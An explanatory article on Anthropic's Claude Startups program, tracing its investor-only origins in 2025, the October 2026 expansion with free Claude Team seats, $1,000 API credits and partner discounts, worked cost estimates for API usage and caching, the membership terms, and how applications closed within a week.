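# Anthropic's Claude Startups program and its October 2026 expansion

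## What was Claude Startups before October 2026?

Claude Startups is a program through which Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, gives young companies free or cheaper use of its products. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded it to offer accepted startups a free year of the Claude Team subscription, $1,000 in credits and discounts from other software companies. Seven days later, the places had run out and Anthropic stopped taking applications, according to Wprost's *Darmowy rok z Claude’em rozszedł się w 7 dni*.

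Claude Startups was already running in 2025, although some press coverage treated it as a few months old. It was much harder to get into then, because a startup could join only if its investor had an arrangement with Anthropic. Startups that joined mostly received credit for one product, the Claude API.

### How Anthropic sells Claude

A company that wants Claude inside its own software uses the API (application programming interface), which lets the software send Claude text and get an answer back. Anthropic charges by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and charges more for output (the answer) than for input (the text sent). Infobae's *Un año gratis de Claude Team y 1.000 dólares en créditos* (2026) gives prices for Claude Opus 5.5, a model on sale in October 2026, of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

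A startup might run a customer-service assistant that, for each question, sends Claude 10,000 tokens of instructions and account history and gets 1,000 tokens back. At those prices, each question costs 6 cents, 4 for the input and 2 for the output, and a hundred thousand questions cost $6,000. The bill grows with the number of customers, whether or not they are paying yet. A careful developer can reduce it by reusing input that Anthropic has cached from an earlier request, which costs only $0.20 per million tokens.

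With a subscription, a company pays a fixed price for each employee who uses Claude in Anthropic's own apps. On Claude Team, the group plan, the more expensive Premium seat has higher usage limits and costs $100 a month per person on annual billing, according to Wprost. Anthropic's *team plan for scientists terms*, which cover a separate discount, describe Team seats as flat-rate, with extra charges for use beyond the included allowance, and exclude the API from the discount as a different product. A startup with ten people on Claude Team therefore still pays for every request that its own software makes, including those from the assistant in the example above.

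Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud platforms, where the customer pays the cloud company. Amazon's service is called Bedrock and Google's is Vertex AI. The API that customers buy directly from Anthropic is called the "first-party" API, and they manage it on a website called the Claude Console.

Amazon cloud credits gave some startups an early way to use Claude for free. In April 2024, TechRadar's *Amazon really wants startups to use AI models including Anthropic* reported that Amazon had begun letting startups spend these credits on other companies' models in Bedrock, including Claude. The largest grants went to companies in the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Amazon funded the credits and ran the platform. Anthropic has not let startups spend its own credits through cloud providers, and in November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Startups* still excluded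 Amazon, Google and Microsoft by name.

An API credit is a prepaid balance that each request draws down. *AI credits for startups in 2026*, a guide from the customer-service software company Fin, describes these credits as usage that a provider gives startups free or at a discount, and notes that they do not cover seats. Once the balance runs out, the customer pays the regular price for further use.

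Anthropic also gave startups higher rate limits. Credits determine how much a company can use in total, while a rate limit caps how much it can send in a given period, such as a minute. A startup with plenty of credit but a low limit can still run into trouble on launch day, when a rush of users pushes it over the cap and some of them get error messages. Anthropic sorts API customers into tiers with different caps and makes new customers wait before they move up, so a young company could not count on buying a higher limit the week before a launch. InnMind's *Claude for Startups*, a listing on a site that collects deals for startups, argues that founders underrate this part of the offer. InnMind has a deal to promote, but the argument seems right for a company about to launch publicly.

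### Access through investors, 2025 to early 2026

The oldest firm date for the program is 22 May 2025. That is the update date of the "Anthropic Startup Program Official Terms" cited in *Claude Startups d'Anthropic* by Tesla Mag, a French publication that joined the program in October 2026. On 23 May 2025, a public Anthropic page described the program as "Available now through our VC partners".

A venture capital firm, or VC, buys shares in young companies in the hope that a few of them will grow very large. A partner VC is one that has joined Anthropic's network. Anthropic asks for firms that invest in "AI-native" startups and whose companies already build on Claude or are keen to. Founders had to ask their investors whether they were partners and, if they were, get a link to the application form from them. Startups without a partner investor could not apply, including those funded only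 by their own revenue.

Members got free API credits, the highest rate limits that Anthropic offers publicly, and invitations to founder events and workshops. The page didn't list the amount of the credits. The page changed little over the summer, and Anthropic still limited the program to partners' companies on both 2 June and 27 August. The number of well-known customers displayed grew from five in May to nineteen in August, including the coding tools Cursor and Replit. Those companies used Claude, but Anthropic did not present them as graduates of the program. Replit had picked Claude in early 2024, according to Anthropic's *The Problem Solvers*.

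Anthropic's welcome sheet for startups backed by one partner, the venture capital firm Glasswing Ventures, went online in July 2025 and includes details missing from the public page. Each company got $1,500 in API credits, usable only on the first-party API, and access to Tier 4 without the usual wait. Anthropic said it set rate limits to reduce misuse of the API. The startups also got an account team, priority support, a dedicated email address for Glasswing's companies, and an account executive to talk to if $1,500 was not enough.

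The sheet is probably older than its upload date. It presents Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Anthropic's most intelligent model, but Anthropic had released better ones by July 2025. If the text was written when that description was still accurate, the arrangement with VCs was running before the May 2025 terms.

The Glasswing text also looks like a template. A sheet online in April 2026, *claude by anthropic*, has a contact address for another investor, Ventures Platform, and repeats much of the Glasswing text with "our API" changed to "their API". The models are newer, from the Claude 4.5 family. The Tier 4 access and the first-party restriction are the same, but the sheet gives no dollar figure, so it is unclear whether $1,500 was a standard grant or one Anthropic had agreed with Glasswing.

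### What changed in May 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic started to address founders directly. On May 14 it published *The founder's playbook* (2026), a guide to building a company around AI. By May 25 it had renamed the program's page *Claude for Startups*. Founders could now apply there themselves and mention their investor on the form, whereas before they had needed the investor's link.

The credits were still for companies with investors. Anthropic wrote "Venture backed? Apply for free credits and priority rate limits" and headed a section further down the page "Supporting venture-backed startups". Founders without investors could attend hackathons, founder days and meetups in six cities. Investors could still apply to become partners and pass credits on to their companies.

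The change was still incomplete in the copy stored on 25 May, which mixes English and German. The German answers to common questions still give the old rule that only companies backed by partner VCs qualify, and tell founders to get the link from their investor. Most likely, the English text was new and Anthropic had not yet revised the German.

Anthropic had terms, a public page and partner VCs for a startup program in 2025. However, Boursorama, a French financial site, reported on 6 October 2026 that the program had launched in May and that several thousand companies already used it. Income Magazine's *Anthropic extinde programul Claude Startups*, citing the American broadcaster CNBC, also gave May as the launch month and attributed the figure of thousands of participants to Anthropic.

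Both can be true if Anthropic launched a new version of an existing program in May 2026, with a new name and a form that founders could fill in themselves. But neither report gives a year, and the oldest dated terms and page are from May 2025, so the reports may refer to that month instead. The 2026 relaunch seems more likely, because Anthropic published a lot of startup material that May and the changes to the page were recent. Neither report quotes an announcement from May, though, and the original program's founding date remains unknown.

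### Who could get credits by summer 2026

By July Anthropic had split the program in two. Any early-stage founder building on Claude could join, with or without venture capital, and would get the events, the community and early news of product launches. Credits and higher rate limits had stricter conditions, which InnMind lists as Anthropic's published terms of that month:

- The company had equity funding from an institutional investor, meaning that an organisation such as a fund had bought shares in it. A founder's savings or a bank loan would not count.
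- It was no more than four years old.
- It had never received startup credits from Anthropic before.

On a plain reading, the last condition barred a company that had taken $1,500 through its investor in 2025 from getting a second grant in 2026, however much it had grown.

To apply, a founder needed a Claude Console account, a company email address, a website and a short description of the product. Anthropic said applying took about two minutes, and it decided on applications case by case. A founder with a partner VC or accelerator could name it when applying, which might bring further benefits.

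Fin checked Anthropic's page in August and found the same conditions, but drew a more optimistic conclusion. Its guide leads with the finding that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, did not require VC funding. That was true for joining the program, but Fin itself lists institutional equity funding as a requirement "in practice" for credits, so a company without outside investors would have been unwise to budget for them. InnMind's reading fits the terms better because it separates the conditions for membership from those for credits.

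The split also affects how to read the figure of several thousand companies. If joining needed no funding and brought no credits by itself, a member could be a company that had received $30,000 or one that had only attended a meetup. Anthropic did not separate the two in the count it gave the press, so multiplying that count by any grant size would not show how much Anthropic had given away.

### How much the credits were worth

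Anthropic did not publish a credit amount in this period, and set the sum and duration for each application at its own discretion. Without an official figure, other websites listed tiers of credits, often copied from one another. Fin criticizes these sites for repeating old numbers after the terms have changed. InnMind calls any figure quoted elsewhere a guess. That is a fair warning about tiers with no named source, but it is too strong as a general claim, since the $1,500 for Glasswing's companies comes from Anthropic's own sheet.

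One partner, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), offers much more. Amii is a Canadian research institute that also supports companies, and its *Claude for Startups Program* offers up to $30,000 in API credits, along with access to Claude Team. To qualify, a startup must be active in one of two Amii programs: ML Exploration, for companies getting started with AI, or Level Up, for those strengthening or scaling what they have. The page is undated, but it uses the name Anthropic was using for the program by May 2026, so the offer probably dates from that year. It may have come before or after the October expansion.

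For the customer-service assistant that costs 6 cents a question, $1,500 pays for 25,000 questions and $30,000 pays for 500,000. At a thousand questions a day, the smaller grant lasts 25 days and the larger one 500 days. This comparison slightly understates Glasswing's relative generosity, because $1,500 is what each company received, while $30,000 is the most an Amii company can receive. Amii does not give the average, and the amounts Anthropic granted to founders who applied on their own in the summer of 2026 are not public.

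## What did the October 2026 offer contain, and what was it worth?

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the summer's unpublished, case-by-case grants with a fixed grant. Every startup it accepted got $1,000 in API credits, and those new to Claude Team also got up to five free seats for a year. Anthropic valued the two together at up to $7,000, according to Wprost, and announced them during SF Tech Week.

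The largest other benefits of membership, by face value, were up to $100,000 in extra API credits for startups whose investors could claim them, and up to $45,000 in discounts and credits from other software companies. Members could also book video calls with Anthropic's Applied AI team, seek a listing on Claude Marketplace and attend events.

Mint's *Anthropic expands Claude Startups programme with $7,000 in benefits* quotes Anthropic's blog post. Boursorama's *Anthropic élargit Claude Startups pour attirer les jeunes entreprises* and Income Magazine, which relays CNBC's report, give the same figures for the Team seats, the credit and the discounts. Mint's headline uses $7,000, while Income Magazine's uses $45,000, all of which comes from companies other than Anthropic.

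### The free year of Claude Team

Claude Team lets a company manage and pay for its employees' accounts in one place. Employees can share "Projects", workspaces that hold documents and past conversations, so nobody has to explain the same background to Claude twice. Infobae describes these features, along with higher usage limits than on Pro, a plan Anthropic sells to individuals.

Other parts of Infobae's description look out of date. It lists only models from the Claude 3 and Claude 4 families, although the same article covers the launch of Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports that Team lacks Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and fixing software. A year earlier, *Claude Code* (2025), an article on the website Gotoki, had reported that Team customers could upgrade to premium features that included the tool.

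The Premium seats in the startup offer probably came with Claude Code. This could be the most useful part of the offer for a software startup, because its engineers could write code on the free seats and save the API credits for the product. The seats still had usage limits, and an engineer who ran coding tasks all day could reach them.

Anthropic had made a similar offer to researchers in August 2026, when *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 Claude seats for scientists for a year, some free and some at a discount. The free ones were Standard seats, which are not as good as the seats eligible startups got.

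The free year was only for companies new to Team. Tesla Mag (2026), which joined the program on 7 October, describes the condition as not having a Team subscription yet. A startup that had bought five Premium seats in September would thus not have got them free, while a competitor new to Team would have. It is less clear whether a company that had tried Team and cancelled could qualify.

### How Anthropic got to $7,000

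Five Premium seats at $100 a month each cost $6,000 for the year, and the API credit adds $1,000, so the $7,000 total is correct. A startup gets all of that value only if it is new to Team, has at least five people who will use the seats, and spends the whole credit before it expires.

People Matters' *Anthropic expands startup programme for AI-native firms* quotes a LinkedIn post by Irina Ghose, Anthropic's managing director in India, that includes two of the offer's qualifications. Ghose wrote that members could get "up to" $7,000, including the free year "if you're new to Team".

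Here is what the offer comes to for some hypothetical startups, at Anthropic's prices:

| Startup | Team seats | API credit used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, new to Team, uses the whole credit | $6,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| Ten people, new to Team, uses the whole credit | $6,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| Two people, new to Team, uses the whole credit | $2,400 | $1,000 | $3,400 |
| Two people, new to Team, product still in testing | $2,400 | $220 | $2,620 |
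| Any size, already on Team, uses the whole credit | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The ten-person company gets no more than the five-person one, and has to pay for seats for its other five employees or leave them without. Infobae reports that the Team plan requires at least five members, though that rule may have changed. If it still applies, Anthropic either waived it for small startups, such as the two-person companies here, or gave them seats they wouldn't use. The table counts only seats that someone uses, since an unused seat saves the company nothing.

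Even these totals overstate the savings for some companies, because they count each seat at the full Premium price. A founder who would otherwise have bought a cheaper Standard seat saves only the Standard price. After the free year, keeping five Premium seats costs a startup $500 a month.

### What $1,000 of API credit buys

TechRadar's *Anthropic is offering startups a free year of Claude Team* reports that the credit became available as soon as Anthropic approved a startup and expired six months later. Tesla Mag, admitted on 7 October 2026, would therefore have until about 7 April 2027 to use it.

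The customer-service assistant from the previous section costs 6 cents a question on Opus 5.5, so $1,000 covers about 16,700 questions, or roughly 90 a day for six months. That is plenty for building a product and testing it with a few friendly customers, but a popular product that gets a thousand questions a day would use up the credit in 17 days.

The expiry date is a bigger problem for a startup that is slow to launch. Two founders who spent the six months testing their assistant with 20 questions a day would use about $220, as in the fourth row of the table, and lose the other $780. They would have done better to apply shortly before their launch, but the places were gone in a week, so they couldn't choose when to apply.

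Caching changes the arithmetic a lot. Much of what the assistant sends to Claude is the same every time, such as the instructions on how to treat customers and the company's refund policy. Cached input costs a twentieth of the normal price, so if 8,000 of the 10,000 input tokens come from the cache, the sum becomes:

- 8,000 cached tokens at $0.20 per million cost $0.0016.
- 2,000 new input tokens at $4 per million cost $0.008.
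- 1,000 output tokens at $20 per million still cost $0.02.

A question now costs just under 3 cents, so the credit covers about 33,800 questions, or 185 a day. If all 10,000 input tokens came from the cache, the cost would fall to 2.2 cents and the credit would cover about 45,500 questions. Nearly all of the remaining cost would be for Claude's answers, so saving more would require shorter answers.

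These are best cases, because they leave out the cost of putting text into the cache, and the cache keeps text only for a limited time. If an assistant gets a question every 15 minutes, the cached text will often have expired and the startup will pay the full price. This rarely happens with a busy assistant, so caching helps most in a product that already has many users.

Cost also depends on the model, and a startup can send easy questions to one of Anthropic's smaller, cheaper ones. In the welcome sheet from Glasswing Ventures (2025), Anthropic described Claude 3.5 Haiku as its fastest and most cost-effective model, and the preferred one for tasks at scale.

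Credit also bought more after Anthropic cut its prices with Opus 5.5. The price of output fell from $25 to $20 per million tokens, and the price of cached input fell by 60%. Anthropic put the overall saving at 40% on typical workloads, according to Infobae. If so, $1,000 of credit in October paid for work that would have cost about $1,670 on the previous Opus. A startup that uses little caching would gain less, since the price of output fell by only 20%.

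Tesla Mag notes that API credits can have tax consequences and that Anthropic leaves members to check the rules in their own countries.

### Why a coding agent uses up the credit faster

A coding agent is a program in which the model works through a software task by itself. It reads files, makes a change, runs the tests, looks at what went wrong and tries again. At each step the program normally sends the model everything that has happened so far, because the model's next step depends on that history. The input therefore grows as the task goes on, and the startup pays for the early parts repeatedly.

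Suppose a task takes 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 1,000 of which the model writes. The last request then contains 200,000 tokens, but the agent sends about 10.1 million input tokens over the whole task. The model writes 100,000 output tokens.

Without caching, each task costs about $42 ($40 for input and $2 for output), so the credit pays for 23 tasks. A team of five, each starting two tasks a day, would use it up on the third day.

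This is where caching is most valuable, since nearly all of each request repeats the one before. With everything but the newest 2,000 tokens coming from the cache, the same task costs about $4.80:

- About 9.9 million cached tokens cost $1.98.
- 200,000 new input tokens cost $0.80.
- 100,000 output tokens cost $2.

The credit now pays for about 210 tasks, and the same team would use it up in three weeks. The step and token counts are invented, and real tasks vary widely. But one task costs as much as 160 questions to the customer-service assistant when both use caching, and as much as 700 when neither does, so a startup that runs agents on its API credits should not expect the credits to last six months.

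Whether the Premium seats include Claude Code affects how far the $1,000 credit goes. An engineer who uses Claude Code through a free seat draws on the seat's allowance instead of the credit. A startup that already had Team, and so got no free seats, would have only the $1,000 for both its agents and its product.

### Advice, Marketplace and events

Members could book virtual office hours with Applied AI, a technical team at Anthropic. TechRadar describes these as a chance to discuss what AI could and could not do for the startup's business. By November, Anthropic was running group sessions instead.

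Anthropic put no price on the office hours, but good advice could be worth more than the credit. If an Anthropic engineer showed the founders of the customer-service company how to cache 8,000 of their 10,000 input tokens, the company would save 3 cents a question. At a thousand questions a day, that comes to more than $1,000 in five weeks, and the saving would continue after the credit expired. A competent developer could also learn about caching from Anthropic's documentation, so the office hours were worth most to founders with problems that the documentation doesn't cover.

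Startups could use Claude Marketplace to reach customers by offering connectors, which link Claude to another company's product or data, and plugins, which add functions to Claude. Mint calls the benefit an "approved listing", which implies that Anthropic had to accept each one. Mint also describes the Marketplace as a place for startups to find connectors and plugins, while TechRadar and People Matters describe it as a way for startups to distribute their own. The second reading seems better, because a startup would not need a listing to get other companies' connectors and plugins.

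The benefit was therefore uneven. A startup that makes accounting software could build a connector and put its product in front of people who already use Claude. The customer-service company, whose assistant runs inside its own app, might have nothing to list. The November version of Anthropic's program page, *Claude Startups*, does not mention the Marketplace as a membership benefit.

The main event was Claude Founder House in San Francisco, where founders could work alongside Anthropic's staff and attend talks and workshops. It ran from 6 to 8 October, starting on the day of the announcement. Tesla Mag was accepted on the second day, and startups that joined after 8 October missed the event. Members could still go to the hackathons, founder days and meetups, and those far from a host city could watch livestreams. Anyone can subscribe to the startup newsletter, which Mint also counts as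 a perk.

### The Claude Startup Stack

The Claude Startup Stack is a bundle of offers from companies that build on Claude. Anthropic groups them under sales, design, data, meetings and engineering, and members redeem each offer with a code in the Claude Console. Tesla Mag and Wprost between them name five partners:

- Linear makes software that engineering teams use to plan and track their work.
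- ElevenLabs makes AI voices.
- Granola takes notes in meetings.
- ClickHouse makes a database for analysing large amounts of data.
- Lovable builds apps and websites from written descriptions.

Anthropic values the bundle at up to $45,000 but does not break the sum down by partner on its public page. A founder deciding whether to apply had no way to tell whether one offer accounted for most of the value or it was spread evenly. This matters because a startup that needs meeting notes and project tracking gains little from a large database credit.

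Discounts are also worth less than credits of the same size, since the startup has to spend money to get them. If a partner takes half off a plan that costs $6,000 a year, the offer is nominally worth $3,000. A startup that would have bought the plan anyway saves $3,000, but one that switches from a free tool because of the discount spends $3,000 it would otherwise have kept.

The partners, not Anthropic, are responsible for these offers. Tesla Mag reports that Anthropic says they come from independent third parties, and that their terms took effect on 6 October and can change without notice. A startup that budgeted its first year around a partner's discount took a risk, and would have been wise to redeem the code early.

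### Extra credits through an investor

The largest amount on offer, up to $100,000 in additional API credits, also had the most conditions. Anthropic wrote that a startup "may be eligible" for these credits and would claim them through its VC. Tesla Mag explains that the investor had to belong to Anthropic's partner network, a restriction similar to the one Anthropic had placed on the whole program in 2025. A company without outside investors could join Claude Startups in October, but it had no investor through which to claim these credits.

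At 6 cents a question, $100,000 pays for almost 1.7 million questions, which would last a young company a long time if the credit didn't expire first. The $1,000 credit expires after six months, but it is unclear whether the larger credits do too. If they do, a startup would have to answer about 9,200 questions a day from the start to use the full $100,000, and few early-stage companies have enough customers for that.

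The amounts partners' companies received are mostly private, but the two known figures are well below the ceiling. Glasswing's companies got $1,500 each in 2025, and Amii advertises up to $30,000. These figures suggest that the amount can depend heavily on the partner. Neither is direct evidence of what the October offer was worth, since the Glasswing grant was older and Amii is a research institute rather than a VC. A founder with a partner VC would need to ask it what it can offer before budgeting for any amount.

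### Why the figures do not add up to one value

Only $1,000 of the $152,000 total ($7,000 plus $45,000 plus $100,000), less than 1%, went to every startup that Anthropic approved. A founder might still count the full total, because TechRadar presents the $45,000 and $100,000 figures as giving the program "a lot more weight".

The three figures also measure different things. The $7,000 is the regular price of products that Anthropic gives away. The $45,000 is mostly or partly discounts on products that a startup would still have to pay for, and the companies offering those discounts can change them. The $100,000 is the most that a startup with the right investor might get. The benefits aren't interchangeable either, because a startup that runs out of API credit can't use a discount on meeting notes to pay for more requests.

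It makes more sense for a founder to count only what the company would otherwise have bought. The two founders who are still testing their product would have paid for two Premium seats ($2,400). They also use $220 of API credit and save, say, $500 on one partner's tool they had already decided to buy. They come out $3,120 ahead, about 2% of the combined figure. A five-person company that uses the full $7,000 and gets $30,000 through its investor could be $37,000 ahead, if it has enough customers to use up the credits.

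## Who could join, on what terms, and how did applications close?

A startup could apply in October 2026 if it was less than five years old or had received funding in the past two years. It did not need a venture capital investor. Mint, working from Anthropic's program page, reports that "bootstrapped" companies, which run on their founders' money and their own sales, could also apply.

### The rules for applicants

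Either condition was enough, so many more companies qualified than in July, when credits required both an age of no more than four years and an institutional investor. Here is how the two sets of rules apply to some hypothetical companies that had never had credits from Anthropic:

| Company | Could get credits in July | Could apply in October |
|---|---|---|
| Three years old, sold shares to a fund last year | Yes | Yes |
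| Three years old, no outside investors | No | Yes |
| Eight years old, sold shares to a fund last year | No | Yes |
| Eight years old, no outside investors | No | No |

Press reports on the October rules don't mention the July rule excluding companies that had already received startup credits, so it is unclear whether a company that received $1,500 through Glasswing Ventures in 2025 could now get another $1,000.

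It is also unclear what counted as funding. In the LinkedIn post that People Matters quotes, Irina Ghose of Anthropic shortened the rule to "founded in the last five years or funded in the last two". "Funded" could cover a government grant or a bank loan as well as a sale of shares. The definition mattered only for companies more than five years old, which had to qualify through funding, since younger ones met the rule by age alone.

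As in July, a founder needed a Claude Console account, a company email address and a short description of the product. The email address had to match the domain of the company's website. This kept out people applying from a free personal email account, but it was a weak check because anyone can register a domain and put up a simple website in an afternoon. Applying therefore took almost no effort, and a free year of software was a good reason to do it.

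Companies could apply from any country where Anthropic offers its services, unless sanctions or export controls ruled them out. Mint lists Russia, China, North Korea, Iran, Cuba, Belarus, Myanmar and Syria as excluded, along with Crimea and some other regions.

Meeting the rules did not guarantee a place. Anthropic reviewed each application individually and admitted members on a rolling basis. According to Tesla Mag, it considered a company's business, funding and use of Claude. Funding could thus still help an applicant even though the program no longer required it. Anthropic did not publish how much each factor counted.

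Tesla Mag's admission to the program suggests that a small business could get in without selling an AI product. Ghose had addressed her appeal to founders building an "AI-native company", but Tesla Mag is a news publication that uses Claude for part of its news monitoring and writing. This is only one case, and Anthropic may have been less selective on the second day, when Tesla Mag got in, than on the sixth.

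### What members agreed to

Two documents set the terms for new members in October 2026. The "Anthropic Startup Program Official Terms" contains most of them and dates from 22 May 2025, when startups could still join only through a partner VC. The "Claude Startups Program Additional Benefits Addendum" covers the partner offers and took effect on 6 October 2026.

Tesla Mag summarizes both documents. It discloses that it is a member of the program and says Anthropic neither asked for the article nor read it before publication. Its free seats give it a reason to favor the program, but this is not much reason to doubt the summary, which mostly picks out clauses a founder might dislike. A bigger limitation is that it gives only a few lines in French on each clause, and a founder with a real dispute would need the exact English wording.

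**Publicity.** Unless the law forbids it, Anthropic can use a member's name and logo to publicly identify it as a recipient and a customer. Members also agree to consider "in good faith" any request for a quotation from an executive or for joint publicity, but they can refuse.

This matters most to a startup that wants to keep its choice of model private. Suppose the customer-service company from the earlier sections sells to banks, and some of them are nervous about sending account data to an outside AI supplier. The company would want to raise the subject itself before a bank finds the company's logo on Anthropic's website.

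Paying for Claude would not entirely avoid the problem, because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* for ordinary business customers also include a clause about using the customer's name in publicity. A startup that feels strongly about this should raise it with Anthropic whether or not it joins the program.

**Disputes.** California law governs the terms, and a member can bring a case only in San Francisco. As far as the law allows, members also give up the right to ask a court for urgent orders, which a judge can make within days, before hearing the full case. An order to take a logo off a website is one example.

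**Liability.** Anthropic's liability is limited to the value of the benefits the member received or $1,000, whichever is lower, so a company that got $37,000 of benefits could recover at most $1,000. Hiring a lawyer in San Francisco would cost a startup in Paris or Bangalore far more than that, so few members would sue.

**Changes.** Anthropic can change, suspend or end the program at any time, and can change the addendum without notice. If Anthropic ended the free Team year after three months, a member with five Premium seats would lose nine months of access, worth $4,500 at the regular price. The member would probably have no claim, since it had agreed that Anthropic could do this, and even a successful claim would recover less than a quarter of the loss.

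**Tax.** Checking the tax rules on its own is a small burden for a startup with a $1,000 credit, since it might owe nothing on the credit if it has little revenue. Tax is a more serious issue for a startup that gets tens of thousands of dollars in credits through its investor.

These seemingly harsh terms are close to those of Anthropic's other free offers. The *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions* cover a free six-month subscription to Claude Ultra for people who maintain open-source software (software whose code anyone can use and change). Under those terms, too, California law applies, San Francisco courts hear disputes, Anthropic can end the program at any time, and recipients are responsible for any tax. Liability is limited to only $100. Joint publicity is explicitly voluntary, though, which is a little less demanding than the promise startups make.

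For most startups, the terms are reasonable in exchange for free software. Because of the clause on changes, however, a company should not commit to spending that depends on the benefits lasting. A founder should also check what happens to the seats after twelve months. Under the open-source terms, the free subscription does not renew automatically, and Anthropic promises 30 days' notice before it resumes billing for any paid subscription it had paused. The October coverage of Claude Startups does not report an equivalent promise.

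### How applications closed

Applications closed seven days after the announcement, according to Wprost, which makes the closing date 13 October 2026. The article's web address gives five days instead, which would make it 11 October. The later date is more likely, since it follows from the article's text and 11 October was a Sunday.

Anthropic said that interest had been "far higher than we expected" and that the current cohort was full. Many applicants were still waiting for an answer. Anthropic did not take their applications any further, but it emailed them all and encouraged them to reapply when the next cohort opened.

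Because the program admitted members on a rolling basis, this outcome depended partly on luck. Tesla Mag had its answer by the second day. A founder who applied the same morning, but whose application needed a closer look, could still have been waiting when the places ran out. A founder who sent a rough product description on the first evening would have done better than one who spent the week improving it.

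Some companies could also lose their eligibility if they have to apply again. A startup founded in December 2021 with no outside funding was under five years old in October 2026 and could apply. If the next cohort opens in January 2027 with the same rules, that startup will be too old. A company that last received funding in November 2024 would also become ineligible. Anthropic could avoid this by judging eligibility from the original application date, but it has not announced that it will.

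Another Anthropic program, described in *Backing EMEA's next builders*, treats unsuccessful applicants better by considering them for future cohorts without a new form. It offers selected applicants in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa a free subscription and access to a private discussion channel. Keeping old applications may be easier in a smaller program, and a startup's description of its product can go out of date quickly. But Anthropic could have let Claude Startups applicants choose between keeping their application on file and starting again.

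### How many startups applied?

Anthropic has not published the number of applications, as Wprost points out. Wprost mentions online posts about "overwhelming demand" and hundreds of thousands of applications, but it doesn't name the people who wrote them or explain how they could know. The number may be right, since applying was quick and the offer was open to most of the world, but the posts are not reliable evidence for it.

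Boursorama and Income Magazine mention thousands of companies, the only figure from Anthropic, but those companies had joined before the expansion. Dividing that figure by the rumoured number of applications would therefore not give Anthropic's acceptance rate for October.

The speed of the closure is also weak evidence of demand, because Anthropic has published neither the number of places nor the number of companies it admitted. Filling 500 places in a week would take far less demand than filling 50,000. Wprost takes the speed as a sign of how much startups want cheap AI tools, and they may well want them, but Anthropic's own explanation supports only the narrower conclusion that more companies applied than it had planned for.

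The size of the grant helps explain why Anthropic would close applications early. At up to $7,000 each, 10,000 new members could receive as much as $70 million of Claude products at regular prices, and 200,000 could receive $1.4 billion. Anthropic's own costs would presumably be lower, and many members would not use their full grant, but an open-ended promise to every eligible startup could have become very expensive. Advice from Anthropic's engineers was also limited by the number of calls they could take each week.

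### Offers with a limit published in advance

Anthropic did not announce how many startups it would accept. Its program for open-source developers, by contrast, is limited to 10,000 recipients, although Anthropic can raise the limit. Anthropic reviews developers' applications until it reaches the limit or closes the application period. The terms, which developers can read before applying, state that it may not consider applications still pending when the program closes.

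Anthropic also published the size of its August offer for scientists, which was 10,000 seats. Its *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) lists the discounted Premium seats at $15 a month each. The October reports on Claude Startups, by contrast, mention no limit or deadline. The terms let Anthropic suspend or end the program at any time, but few founders would take that to mean they had a week to apply.

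A published limit is less useful if the company doesn't also publish how many places are left. An open-source developer who applies today knows there are 10,000 places but can't tell from the terms whether Anthropic has filled 500 of them or 9,900. For startups, the most helpful thing would have been a running count, which would have shown by the third or fourth day that places were going fast.

The open-source program also has much stricter entry rules, which probably slow down applications. Developers can qualify in several ways, for example if:

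- other people download their software packages at least 200,000 times a month in total.
- at least 500 other code repositories depend on their projects.
- other projects' maintainers have accepted at least 100 of their code contributions in the past twelve months.

Anthropic checks these claims against the developer's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and against public download records. The account must be at least two years old. Developers who miss the thresholds can still apply if important software depends on their work, but they have to explain why. Someone who didn't already qualify could not become eligible within days of learning about the offer, whereas someone who had just founded a company could for Claude Startups.

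Strict numerical rules also have drawbacks. People try to inflate the numbers, and the open-source terms list tricks that lead to disqualification, such as bot accounts and purchased engagement. A similar rule for startups might require a minimum revenue or number of customers, which would have kept out the companies that needed help most, those still building their first product. A cap on the number of startups, with a published count, seems like the better fix.

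Anthropic treated startups better than open-source applicants in one way. It emailed the founders whose applications were pending in October, which let them make other plans. It contacts open-source applicants only if it approves them, so the others never learn whether it has rejected them or hasn't decided yet.

Existing customers, however, did worse under Claude Startups than under the open-source and EMEA programs, because it gave free seats only to companies new to Team. The open-source program pauses a recipient's paid subscription for the six free months, and the EMEA program adds three free months after the paid subscription runs out. Both arrangements let a paying customer benefit as much as a new one. Anthropic could have done the same for startups already on Team, but it would have given up revenue it was already receiving.

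### How the program page changed

By November, Anthropic had changed its description of the program as well as closing it. The table compares what Mint and Tesla Mag reported from the page in October with Anthropic's later version:

| | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Open | Closed until the next cohort |
| Age and funding rule | Under five years old, or funded in the past two | Not given |
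| Free year of Claude Team | Up to five Premium seats for companies new to Team | Not mentioned |
| API credit for every member | $1,000 | Not mentioned |
| Credits through a partner VC | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| Partner offers | Up to $45,000 | Up to $45,000 |
| Help from the Applied AI team | Office hours that members could book | Group sessions every two weeks |

Members now get less from the Applied AI sessions. Instead of private calls, Anthropic holds a webinar on a topic it chooses, followed by audience questions. The customer-service company could still ask how to cache its instructions, but it would have to share the time with other attendees and describe its product in front of founders who might be competitors.

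This change makes sense given how much staff time individual calls could take. If 5,000 members each booked a half-hour call once a month, the calls would take 2,500 hours, full-time work for more than 15 people. A webinar takes the same few hours whether 50 or 5,000 founders attend. Many founders also have the same questions, which staff can answer well in a webinar. Founders with unusual technical problems lose the most from the change.

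The absence of the free year and $1,000 credit is harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote that the program "is continuing for current members" and listed partner offers, group sessions and event invitations as the benefits of membership. A member with five free seats would expect to see those seats listed.

Anthropic may have left these benefits off the page simply because applications had closed, though. It gave the credit once, on approval, so by November there was no more of it to hand out. Companies received the free year on joining, so Anthropic had no reason to advertise it while nobody could join. The later page still explains where members can spend "Claude Startups credits" and describes the credits available through investors as "additional". That wording makes more sense if members have a basic credit too, but it could also be left over from October, since Anthropic had been slow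 to update parts of the page before.

Members admitted in October most likely kept both benefits. Taking away their seats a few weeks after granting them would have been drastic, and the page doesn't announce it. Neither Anthropic nor any member has publicly confirmed this, but Tesla Mag has promised to report on how the program changes its work, which may settle the question for at least that company.

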